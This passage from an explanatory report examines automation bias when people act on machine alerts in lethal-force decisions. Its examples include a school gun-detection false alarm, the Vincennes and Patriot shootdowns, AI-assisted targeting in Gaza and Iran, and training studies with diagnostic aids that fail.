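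But the students with the more capable aid had more trouble when the researchers took it away at the end of the night. The same could happen to an exhausted soldier whose fire-control sight runs out of power before dawn. Losing the sight would hurt her most when she was tired, because that is when it would have helped her most.

An aid can also help tired people more than rested ones even if they catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose that an identification aid mislabels 50 people in 1,000, and that a shooter always accepts its correct labels. These figures are invented:

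| | Wrong decisions without the aid | Aid's mistakes she catches | Wrong decisions with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested shooter | 100 | 30 of 50 | 20 |
| Tired shooter | 200 | 15 of 50 | 35 |

The aid prevents 80 wrong decisions by the rested shooter and 165 by the tired one, so an army would have good reason to issue it for night operations. But the tired shooter fails to catch 35 of the aid's mistakes, compared with 20 for the rested shooter. In each of those cases her own judgment matches the display, so nothing prompts her to look again. If she is also more confident in her errors, as the sonar operators were, these mistakes will be especially hard to catch.

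No published experiment seems to have combined fatigue, an aid and a decision to shoot. The sonar experiment comes closest, but its operators marked objects on the seabed and could change their answers. Researchers could have soldiers use an identification aid on a range after a night's sleep and after a night without any. The aid would fail once, after a long run of correct labels. The researchers would also need a group without the aid in both conditions, and should record where the soldiers look before firing. Fear would be harder to add, since soldiers reported little anxiety when Cantelon and colleagues used shocks.

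## What happens when a machine alert sends police to a suspected gun?

In October 2025, an AI camera system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, misidentified a bag of crisps as a gun. Officials cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but police still came and handcuffed four boys at gunpoint. The machine affected what the officers expected to find, though it had no part in aiming their weapons.

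### How police work differs from combat

In most of the military experiments, a mark or label appeared while the soldier was looking at the target. Police officers more often get a machine's claim by radio or phone before they arrive, and other people may have reworded it. That leaves some time to check the claim, but an officer driving to a school can't check it unless someone sends her the image that triggered the alert. If her pistol has an aiming aid such as a red-dot sight, it can't correct a false message about who is armed.

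Most people whom police meet are unarmed, so a false alarm will usually lead officers to someone harmless. Legally, a soldier at war may generally shoot an enemy fighter who isn't threatening anyone at that moment, but a police officer may not shoot someone merely for being a suspect. American courts judge whether the officer's use of deadly force was reasonable. Blair and colleagues ran their reaction-time tests to inform that standard.

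Whether a shooting was reasonable depends heavily on what the officer knew at the time. A false alert can therefore make police more likely to shoot an unarmed person and make the shooting easier to defend. The trade publication Police1 uses the term "mistake-of-fact" confrontations for encounters in which police wrongly perceive someone as armed and dangerous, and counts them among the most controversial events in criminal justice.

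### What a warning does to the officer who hears it

Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver and a former police officer, tested how much an advance message affects how officers respond. In his experiment, published in 2020, more than 300 serving officers carried laser guns and responded to a scene on a big screen, according to Forensic Magazine's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*. They first heard one of three versions of a simulated dispatch call about a possible trespass.

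In Inlander's *Study*, a man on a screen pulled out a mobile phone. Of the officers who had heard that he might have a gun, 62% shot him, compared with 6% of those who had heard that he appeared to be holding a phone.

If the message didn't affect how well officers could see the phone, the gap amounts to a shift of about 1.9 standard deviations in the response criterion. In the doorway experiment by Wilson and colleagues, raising the share of foes from 11% to 89% moved the criterion by about 1.0 standard deviation. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ. The gap in Taylor's experiment also combines the harm of a false warning with the benefit of a correct description, so the false warning alone probably accounts for less than 56 percentage points.

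Taylor concludes that officers often act on what they already believe about a situation, and Inlander adds that his study undermines the idea that they can evaluate a changing scene objectively. Still, 38% of the officers who had heard about a gun did not shoot. Officers warned by a usually reliable dispatcher also have good reason to need somewhat less evidence before shooting. How unreasonable the shots were depends on how clearly and for how long the officers could see the phone before they fired.

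Dispatch also seems to affect how officers classify real incidents. The Council on Criminal Justice (2024) quotes researcher Jessica Gillooly's finding that officers were about 42 percentage points more likely to code a mental-health or public-assault call as high priority at the scene if dispatch had too. Dispatchers and officers would naturally both give serious incidents a high code, so the figure measures dispatch's influence only if the calls were otherwise alike.

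According to Gillooly (2019), a high priority also brings more police cars, makes officers drive faster and primes them for danger before the encounter starts. One example is the 2009 arrest of the Harvard professor Henry Louis Gates Jr., who was trying to unjam his own front door when an officer arrived to investigate a possible break-in.

The officers in Taylor's study heard a human dispatcher. The result probably applies best when a person relays a machine's alert, because the officer hears the same sort of message either way. It is less clear how an officer would respond if she knew that software had raised the alarm. She might discount it after several false alarms, or trust a camera more than a nervous caller. The West Point cadets followed AI and human analysts about equally often, but they were judging aircraft.

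A camera alert can also include a picture, which a phone call about a trespasser usually doesn't. An officer who studies the picture on the way can judge for herself whether it shows a gun, but one who never opens it is in much the same position as the officers in the experiment.

### The alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County's school district introduced gun-detection software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, in 2023. By spring 2024, the software was searching video from more than 7,000 existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. Omnilert's staff review possible gun detections before forwarding them to the schools, according to Matthews's *What is Omnilalert?* (2026). The district's safety officials then decide whether to call the police. Principals also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for their awareness, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October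 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was sitting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, eating Doritos. Omnilert's software flagged him and, according to a lawsuit the four boys later filed, put the probability of a firearm at 90%. The company's staff looked at the image and forwarded it.

| Time | What people did | Status of the alert |
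|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sent the alert to the schools and the police | Awaiting review |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant reviewed it and cancelled it | Cancelled |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the original alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours | Cancelled, but the principal had not noticed |
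| 7:21 | Dispatch sent officers | Cancelled |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Cancelled, but the responding officers had not seen the cancellation |

The dispatch time comes from the lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, and the other times come from the school district. CBS News Baltimore's *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, but by the district's account it came about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

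*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) summarises the boys' account of what followed. At least six police cars pulled up. Eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the boys, ordered them to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. They found no weapon. One officer thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

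The principal's message said that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. If that second-hand account is right, the uncertain message seems to have become a report of a person with a weapon by the time police arrived.

### Was this automation bias?

The principal told state investigators that she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police before she noticed that the alert had been cancelled, according to The Baltimore Banner. She had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation.

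The responding officers had even less reason to doubt the report. The lawsuit alleges that they had the picture but didn't review it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. If so, they skipped a check that might have helped. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes body-camera footage of officers gathering around the picture afterwards, when several concluded that the object looked more like a bag.

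But by then they had searched Allen and knew he had no gun, so their verdict doesn't show what they would have seen before the search. The three officials' decision to cancel the alert is better evidence that a careful viewer could recognise the mistake. Omnilert's reviewers had looked at the image before those officials did and missed the mistake.

Kenwood combined several conditions that could lead to a shooting, but nobody fired, so it doesn't show that false alerts cause shootings. The officers expected a gun, some already had their own guns out, and a frightened boy might have moved suddenly with something shiny in his hand. Fear could have made the officers rely more on what they expected. How they held their guns also affected the risk. Heusler and Sutter cite a simulator experiment in which a lower muzzle position made officers less likely to shoot an unarmed suspect without slowing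 them much.

### What the inquiries found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported in November 2025 that the alert was triggered by the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an object extending slightly beyond his fingers near his hip, and not by the crisp packet alone. Matthews adds that the object's reflectivity also contributed.

The inspector general also found weaknesses in training and procedure. Administrators reportedly received in-person training before the system went live, but investigators couldn't verify this because nobody produced attendance records. They recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone would see alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police that November.

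According to The Baltimore Banner, the inspector general concluded that the software "did not show any bias", since it analyzes moving objects and not a person's race or gender. But software that never receives race as an input can still make more mistakes about some groups, for instance if it handles some lighting or skin tones badly, and only a comparison of its error rates across groups would reveal this. The finding also does not address how people respond to the software's alerts. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, questioned whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys, who are Black, had been white.

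Police said their officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That standard resembles the legal test of reasonableness. It may be a fair defence for an officer who knew only that someone had reported a weapon, but it is a poor one for the department, because one of its sergeants had helped cancel the alert. The Baltimore Banner reports that ten of the 15 people who received the original notification worked for the department.

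The boys sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a ban on the system until the county improves how it verifies alerts, communicates cancellations and trains staff. Their lawyers argue in *Omnilert Litigation* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law) that an AI alert alone should not justify a stop or search. No court has ruled yet. Omnilert apologised for what the students went through, said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled", and promised to respond in court.

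### Why most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate detector will mostly raise false alarms if guns are rare enough. Suppose that one camera scene in 10,000 contains a gun, and that a detector catches 99% of the guns and wrongly flags 0.1% of the scenes without one. In a million scenes, it would produce these alerts:

| | Scenes | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| With a gun | 100 | 99 |
| Without a gun | 999,900 | about 1,000 |

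Only 99 of about 1,099 alerts, or 9%, are real. With p for the share of scenes that contain a gun, s for the share of guns the detector catches, and f for its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

s × p ÷ [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

Catching every gun would barely improve this figure. The false-alarm rate would have to fall tenfold, to about 0.01%, for half of the alerts to be real.

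The 9% figure matters to an officer deciding whether to fire. Suppose she glimpses an object, and the glimpse is nine times as likely if the man has a phone as if he has a gun. If she arrived knowing that 9% of alerts are real, she should think there is about a 1% chance that he is armed. If she arrived 90% sure that a report of "a man with a gun" was true, the same glimpse should lower her estimate only to 50%.

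Human review can remove most false alerts. If a reviewer passes on 95% of the real alerts in the example and 10% of the false ones, about 94 real and 100 false alerts remain, so nearly half are real. But this calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. In practice, the reviewer sees the same image that the software analyzed and knows that the software flagged it.

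At a Florida middle school, software from another company, ZeroEyes, flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the school went into lockdown, even though the company's analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before notifying anyone.

In Baltimore County, review removed most of the false alarms, but real threats were so rare that few of the remaining alerts needed a police response. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Over two years, fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the schools required notifying the police. So out of every 10,000 objects flagged, about 400 reached the schools and fewer than four required a call to the police.

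The boys' lawsuit calls more than 99% of the alerts false positives. Matthews points out that this goes further than the inspector general's figures, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Even so, the record casts doubt on the 90% probability attached to Allen's image. If that rating were accurate, about nine in ten images given it would show a gun. One could check this by sorting past alerts by rating.

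Experience with false alarms may also explain why the central safety staff recognised the bag so quickly. Lon Engel, one of the boys' lawyers, says the county gets 12 false positives a day. That averages about one every two weeks at each of its 165 schools. Central staff would see all of them, so they would have far more practice than a principal at recognising one.

Omnilert says that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". That justifies showing a reviewer many doubtful images, since checking each one takes little effort, but it doesn't justify sending armed officers on equally weak evidence. Schools can also tire of false alarms. A Pennsylvania high school switched off a different detector, Wi-AI, after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons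 detector* (2026). Abandoning an aid that is wrong often enough is a sensible choice rather than algorithm aversion.

### When no alert comes

A camera system can also miss a gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing a 16-year-old student and wounding another before killing himself. The school's Omnilert system was running but raised no alert because the gun was not visible to the cameras using the software, as the company confirmed in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026).

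A detector's catch rate normally applies only to guns that its cameras can see. The detector in the example catches 99% of visible guns, but if half of all guns stay in bags or pockets, it catches less than half overall. An officer who took the lack of an alert as proof that nobody was armed could make an omission error. There is no sign that anyone at Antioch made that mistake.

Undark reports little or no empirical evidence that gun-detection systems have prevented shootings in places like schools. A Baltimore County councilman said officials had shared examples of Omnilert's information helping to prevent bad outcomes, but the public statement described none of them.

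### Alerts from sound

Gunshot-detection systems use microphones to pick up a bang and software to estimate where it came from, so an alert identifies a place but not a person. Suppose that such an alert is right 90% of the time, that the shooter is still there half of the time when police arrive, and that officers find ten people nearby. Each of the ten then has a 4.5% chance of being the shooter (0.9 × 0.5 ÷ 10). An officer who has heard only that someone fired a gun might be suspicious of all of them.

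It is hard to measure how often these alerts are right. If officers find a cartridge case or a wounded person, there probably was a shot, but if they find nothing, the sound may have been a firework or the shooter may have left no trace. The share of alerts that lead to evidence of a shooting is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of the system's accuracy, and a vendor can fairly object if critics count all the others as false alarms. That share still matters to the people police stop, because it measures how often officers confirm the reason they were sent.

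Even perfectly accurate alerts could change how officers treat people. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare police responses to alerts with responses to emergency calls about gunfire in the same neighbourhoods at the same times of day. They would need to record how often officers drew their guns, whom they searched, and how often they found a weapon.

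## What do real military engagements show about trust in machines?

In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner that they thought was diving towards them, although the ship's computers had recorded it climbing. In 2003 an American missile crew shot down a British aircraft that their computer had classified as an enemy missile. The official inquiries only partly support the common view that the first crew trusted a machine too little and the second trusted one too much.

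These people were judging aircraft from symbols and numbers on screens, not aiming rifles. They worked in teams and had minutes to decide instead of fractions of a second. Their cases are therefore more informative about identification aids than about aiming aids.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The cruiser USS Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radars and computers that can track many aircraft at once. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later the captain, Will Rogers, ordered his crew to fire. Two missiles destroyed the plane and killed all 290 people aboard, according to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*. Fogarty (1988) reconstructed the events from testimony and the ship's data tapes in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding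 the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*.

| Iranian time | On the ship | The airliner |
|---|---|---|
| 10:13 | Vincennes and another American ship open fire on gunboats | On the ground, behind schedule |
| 10:17 | Radar picks up an aircraft | Takes off, 27 minutes late |
| Next few minutes | An operator announces that it is an F-14 fighter | Climbing and sending a civilian code |
| About 10:20 | The captain learns of a possible threat, and one of the ship's two guns jams | Climbing towards the ship |
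| Shortly before 10:24 | A coordinator repeatedly reports that the aircraft is descending | Still climbing |
| 10:24 | The captain orders the crew to fire | At about 13,000 feet, nine miles away |

The ship's four large screens showed each aircraft as a symbol, with its course and speed, but could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared on a small readout at each console, including those of the coordinator who reported the descent and the air-defence officer who passed his reports to the captain. General George Crist, then head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that a quick look would have shown the altitude rising.

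The air-defence officer didn't look at the data. He told the inquiry that it meant nothing to him at that point "because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Captain Rogers relied on the officer in turn. Rogers's own display was set to the gunboats, and he usually left the readouts to operators who he thought could read them better.

Crist found the coordinator's mistake hard to explain, because the coordinator was reporting the opposite of what his readout would have shown. A Navy medical team suggested fatigue, stress and the "scenario fulfilment" Arkin mentions as causes. The coordinator was sure an F-14 was approaching and worried that the gunboats were distracting everyone else, and by the end he was shouting.

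The ship's organisation also made the error harder to catch. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, and a less experienced officer had taken over that officer's old post. Crist thought this removed a second check on reports from the operators. So many people were using the internal voice circuit that it was hard to pass on information.

### Did the crew trust the machine too little?

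The computers had the right altitude, but the crew acted on a wrong one. This could suggest too little trust in the machine, except that nobody seems to have compared the computer's figure with a colleague's report and rejected it. The air-defence officer trusted a person who he assumed was reading from the machine. The investigators could not extract data from the display system, which limits what can be known about the figures on the senior officers' screens.

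The mistake had begun with a misleading machine reading. The airliner answered the ship's friend-or-foe queries with a civilian code throughout its flight, but one operator's device also registered, once or possibly twice, a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The device picked up replies from a set distance. The operator had set it to cover the airfield at Bandar Abbas, and the setting didn't follow the plane as it flew away, so the military code may have come from an aircraft parked there. Aegis itself recorded only the civilian code.

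The operator therefore trusted one reading too much, while others failed to use a different, correct reading. Even so, the civilian code was not strong evidence against an F-14, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent civilian codes too.

Crist and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted the report was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. He also thought the crew would have treated the plane much the same without the F-14 label, since they had already marked it "unidentified assumed hostile". Crist sent the air-defence officer a letter of censure, but Crowe opposed it and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

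Crowe and Crist also differed on how long there was to check. Crowe gives 20 to 30 seconds between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire, while Crist criticises the officer's conduct over the final minute and forty seconds. Either was long enough to read a number, though someone with no reason to doubt it might not have checked in that time.

Crowe gave more weight to the ship's other difficulties. The aircraft had come from a military airfield, it was heading for the ship, and it didn't answer warnings. But silence was weak evidence because it can have innocent causes, as an "unknown" reading could in Kogler's test of friend-or-foe devices. Fogarty found that the American ships' warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

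The crew's orders also made them more ready to fire. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the Navy told its captains that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. In signal-detection terms, the Navy lowered the criterion for firing in response to a missed threat.

Crowe wrote that Aegis had performed as designed, but he wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to separate vital information from the rest. This supports Cummings's view that poor display design contributed to the disaster. Even if a crew trusts the system, a correct number is of limited use when few people look at it.

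### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was flying straight at them. They sent a friend-or-foe query, got no answer and fired. The target was a Royal Air Force Tornado that had just begun descending towards its base, and both men aboard died.

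The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes between the false classification and the Tornado's destruction. That includes the missile's flight, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict.

The crew could check very little in that minute. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had no wider view of which aircraft were flying. They also lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted friend-or-foe signal that all coalition aircraft used.

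The query they did send was hardly an independent check, because Patriot's computer already counted the absence of a reply as one sign of an enemy missile. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, so its failure to reply contributed to the false classification and then seemed to confirm it. The British board of inquiry thought that a power failure was the most likely cause of the fault, and that the cockpit might not have displayed a warning. A query in Mode 1 might also have gone unanswered, although the board did count the missing codes as a contributory factor.

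Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because Patriot would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the symbol had been correct, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew.

The board listed eight contributory factors. One was the crew's training, which taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but did not focus on recognising false alarms. Another was Patriot's rules for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which its programmers had made broad enough to cover missiles from all over the world. Narrower rules based on Iraq's weapons would have been safer. The other six were the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation, friend-or-foe procedures on the ground, the Tornado's transponder, flight routes that took no account of where the batteries were, and misleading instructions to aircrew.

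The crew trusted the machine, and the machine was wrong. This may not have been automation bias, though, because a commission error requires contrary evidence that the person could have used. The Register (2004) quotes a description of the soldiers as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology, but the British summary calls them fully trained and says they followed their rules of engagement. The people who wrote the criteria and taught crews to rely on them are more open to the charge of excessive trust than the soldiers at the console.

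Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), lists the case as a misclassification followed by approval to fire. A person therefore had a chance to stop the shot, but the approval alone doesn't show what they could have checked.

A more recent shootdown shows that someone may notice a contradiction on the display and still be too late. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighter jets over the Red Sea, hitting one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. The first clear warning from outside the cruiser came from a legal officer in its strike group, who saw "blue tracks", the marks for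 friendly forces, on a contact that others had treated as an enemy cruise missile. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the strike group's watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

### How long did officers review Lavender's output?

Human approval protects people only if the reviewer looks at something that could reveal a mistake. Accounts conflict on how far reviewers did this with Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza.

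In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. Abraham wrote that officers used that time mainly to confirm that the target was male, even though an internal check had found that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

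The Israeli military replied that it did not use AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine every target independently.

The two accounts could both be true, since analysts may have been ordered to examine each target properly and still have spent 20 seconds on it. But one officer's estimate of his own pace does not establish how long the others took, and nobody has published records of review times. Hehir's statement that operators in Gaza spent only seconds on a strike is therefore disputed.

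What a reviewer checks matters at least as much as how long the check takes. Suppose a system wrongly marks 100 people, 95 of them men. A reviewer who checks only the person's sex removes five mistakes and approves the other 95, whether the check takes 20 seconds or 20 minutes. This check would catch almost none of the errors that matter, such as confusing a militant with a relative or someone who has the same name.

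If Abraham's sources are right, and the reviewers had better evidence within reach and time to use it, their behaviour fits the definition of automation bias better than the Patriot crew's does. The reviewers faced no immediate missile threat. But they may have been following orders about how quickly to work, in which case their pace is weak evidence of how much they personally trusted the system.

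### Maven and the Minab school strike

The United States used Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled planning system, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI systems helped staff process information quickly while humans made the final decisions about what to attack.

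American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Press accounts differ slightly on the software's role. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and that Claude, the Anthropic language model built into it, ranked targets by importance. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

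On that first day, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, most of them children, according to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm. The school was less than 100 yards from an Iranian naval base and had once stood inside the base's perimeter.

The best-supported explanation is that the Americans used old information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database, where the building was still listed as a military facility. A planner who checked Maven against that database would have found that the two agreed, much as the Patriot crew's query agreed with the symbol on their screen.

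Military Times also cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time. That figure has little bearing on Minab, because software could recognise a building correctly without detecting that children had started going to school there.

Anonymous officials disagree on whether people relied too much on the software. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they made an omission error by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the information was sound. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

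CNN's sources described almost the reverse. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), they said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts telling users to recheck outdated intelligence, but officials ignored them to move faster. On that account, people put too little weight on a machine's correct warning. Both accounts could be true if different staff or software were involved. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed people instead of AI. But that distinction doesn't settle much, since people can be at fault for how they used a machine.

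The Pentagon has not disclosed what part, if any, AI played in selecting the school. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings of its investigation. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. The findings were still unpublished on 23 October, when the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Even if he is right, it is still unknown who or what proposed the school as a target, and what the person who approved it looked at.

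### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated among American forces with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A chatbot had produced the claim. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

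An analyst at a special operations command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, according to The Tribune's *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US-China military confrontation*, which relays CNN's account.

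Four unnamed sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and discovered the mistake. One source said it "almost started a war". Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that CNN could not establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, and that neither the Pentagon nor the command where the reporting originated responded to CNN's questions.

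If their account is accurate, only the analyst is known to have trusted the chatbot. The people who planned the boarding trusted what looked like an ordinary intelligence report. They could not take the chatbot's reliability into account without knowing that one had been used. Something similar seems to have happened at Kenwood High School, where the principal's doubt apparently didn't reach the officers.

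The boarding party would have been like the officers in Taylor's experiment who had heard a false warning of a gun. Sailors who expected nuclear smugglers might have seen a crew member's sudden movement as a threat. A chatbot could therefore have influenced a decision to shoot, even though it was not connected to any weapon.

### What single cases can show

These cases show that certain failures can happen, and the two older inquiries also show how they happened. On the Vincennes, an officer relied on a colleague's spoken report although the correct number was on his own console. In Kuwait, a single fault caused a false classification and also kept the check from catching it. Designers can look for the same weaknesses in a soldier's sight or a police alert system.

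Individual cases cannot show how often such failures happen, because investigators usually start work after something has gone badly wrong and rarely examine the occasions when people caught a mistake or correctly trusted an aid. More than 1,000 targets hit in a day and one known strike on a school do not establish an error rate of one in 1,000, because nobody has published an equally close examination of the other strikes.

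These cases also don't show what people would have done without the aid. Suppose that one force uses targeting software and wrongly hits 10 of 10,000 targets, while a similar force without it wrongly hits 30. The first force would face ten inquiries, and each might describe misplaced trust in a machine. No inquiry would cover the 20 wrongful strikes that the software prevented. Without Aegis, the crew of the Vincennes would have had a poorer record of the airliner's altitude and might have had less time to decide.

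Hindsight can make contrary evidence look more obvious than it was. An investigator who knows that the aircraft was an airliner can pick out the one readout that mattered, but the crew of the Vincennes had to notice it while dealing with gunboats, a jammed gun, and turns so sharp that books fell off the desks. Investigators and witnesses may also have a stake in the findings. The American military investigated its own crew, and both Palantir and the officials who talk about Minab have reasons to place the blame elsewhere.

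Routine records could fill some gaps in the inquiries. Fogarty found that American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times in the month before the shootdown, and only two of those challenges were to commercial flights. If the ships had kept their data and voice recordings, researchers could have counted how often crew members reported the wrong altitude on days when nobody fired.

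## Which training and design measures help?

In laboratory experiments, engineering students who experienced an aid's failures during training checked it more carefully afterwards and followed fewer of its mistakes. Experiments on shooters have tested other kinds of training, mostly in where to look and when to hold fire, and none involved an aid.

### Practising with an aid that fails

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 88 students on a simulated life-support system like the one the sleepy Berlin students supervised. The researchers told all of them that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students. It then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before a final wrong diagnosis.

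| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

One early failure cut commission errors by about three quarters overall, but almost all of the difference comes from students who met the second failure soon after the first. When the second failure came after 20 correct diagnoses, three students in one group and two in the other made the error.

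There is better evidence that the early failure had a lasting effect on how people checked. In the longer sessions, students who had experienced it looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others. They kept this up even as their trust in the aid recovered, and the extra checking added no measurable time. Still, these sessions lasted about two hours, and a soldier's display might work for months between failures.

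The training seems to protect people only against the kind of failure they have practised. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied 24 students on a similar simulation. During training, half saw the aid miss two of ten faults, while the other half were only told that it might miss some. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 80% of the students who had only been told about failures did not notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. But when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, about three quarters of the students followed it, and the training made no difference.

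An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, found the opposite pattern. Students who had practised with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent. Such practice should reduce commission errors but not omission errors.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that people judge an aid's alarms and its diagnoses separately. Wrong diagnoses and missing alarms also require different habits. A diagnosis gives the user something to check, but when there is no alarm she has to decide for herself to look. A soldier who has practised only with phones that the aid labels as guns may therefore learn to check labels but still overlook an armed man the display hasn't marked. She would need practice with mislabelled phones, unmarked armed men, and armed men labelled "unarmed".

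The untrained students learned quickly after the aid first missed a fault. When it missed a second, only 22% of them overlooked it, about the same share as in the trained group. In effect, the training let people learn from the first miss before it mattered, which is valuable when that miss could otherwise be a failure to detect a man with a rifle.

More checking doesn't always expose an aid's mistake. Of the 11 students in the experiment by Manzey and colleagues who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that could have exposed it. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three remembered a gas flow as normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much too low. An officer could likewise look at a man's hand and see the gun that a label had led her to expect. Instructors who track only where trainees look would miss this, so they should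 also ask what trainees saw.

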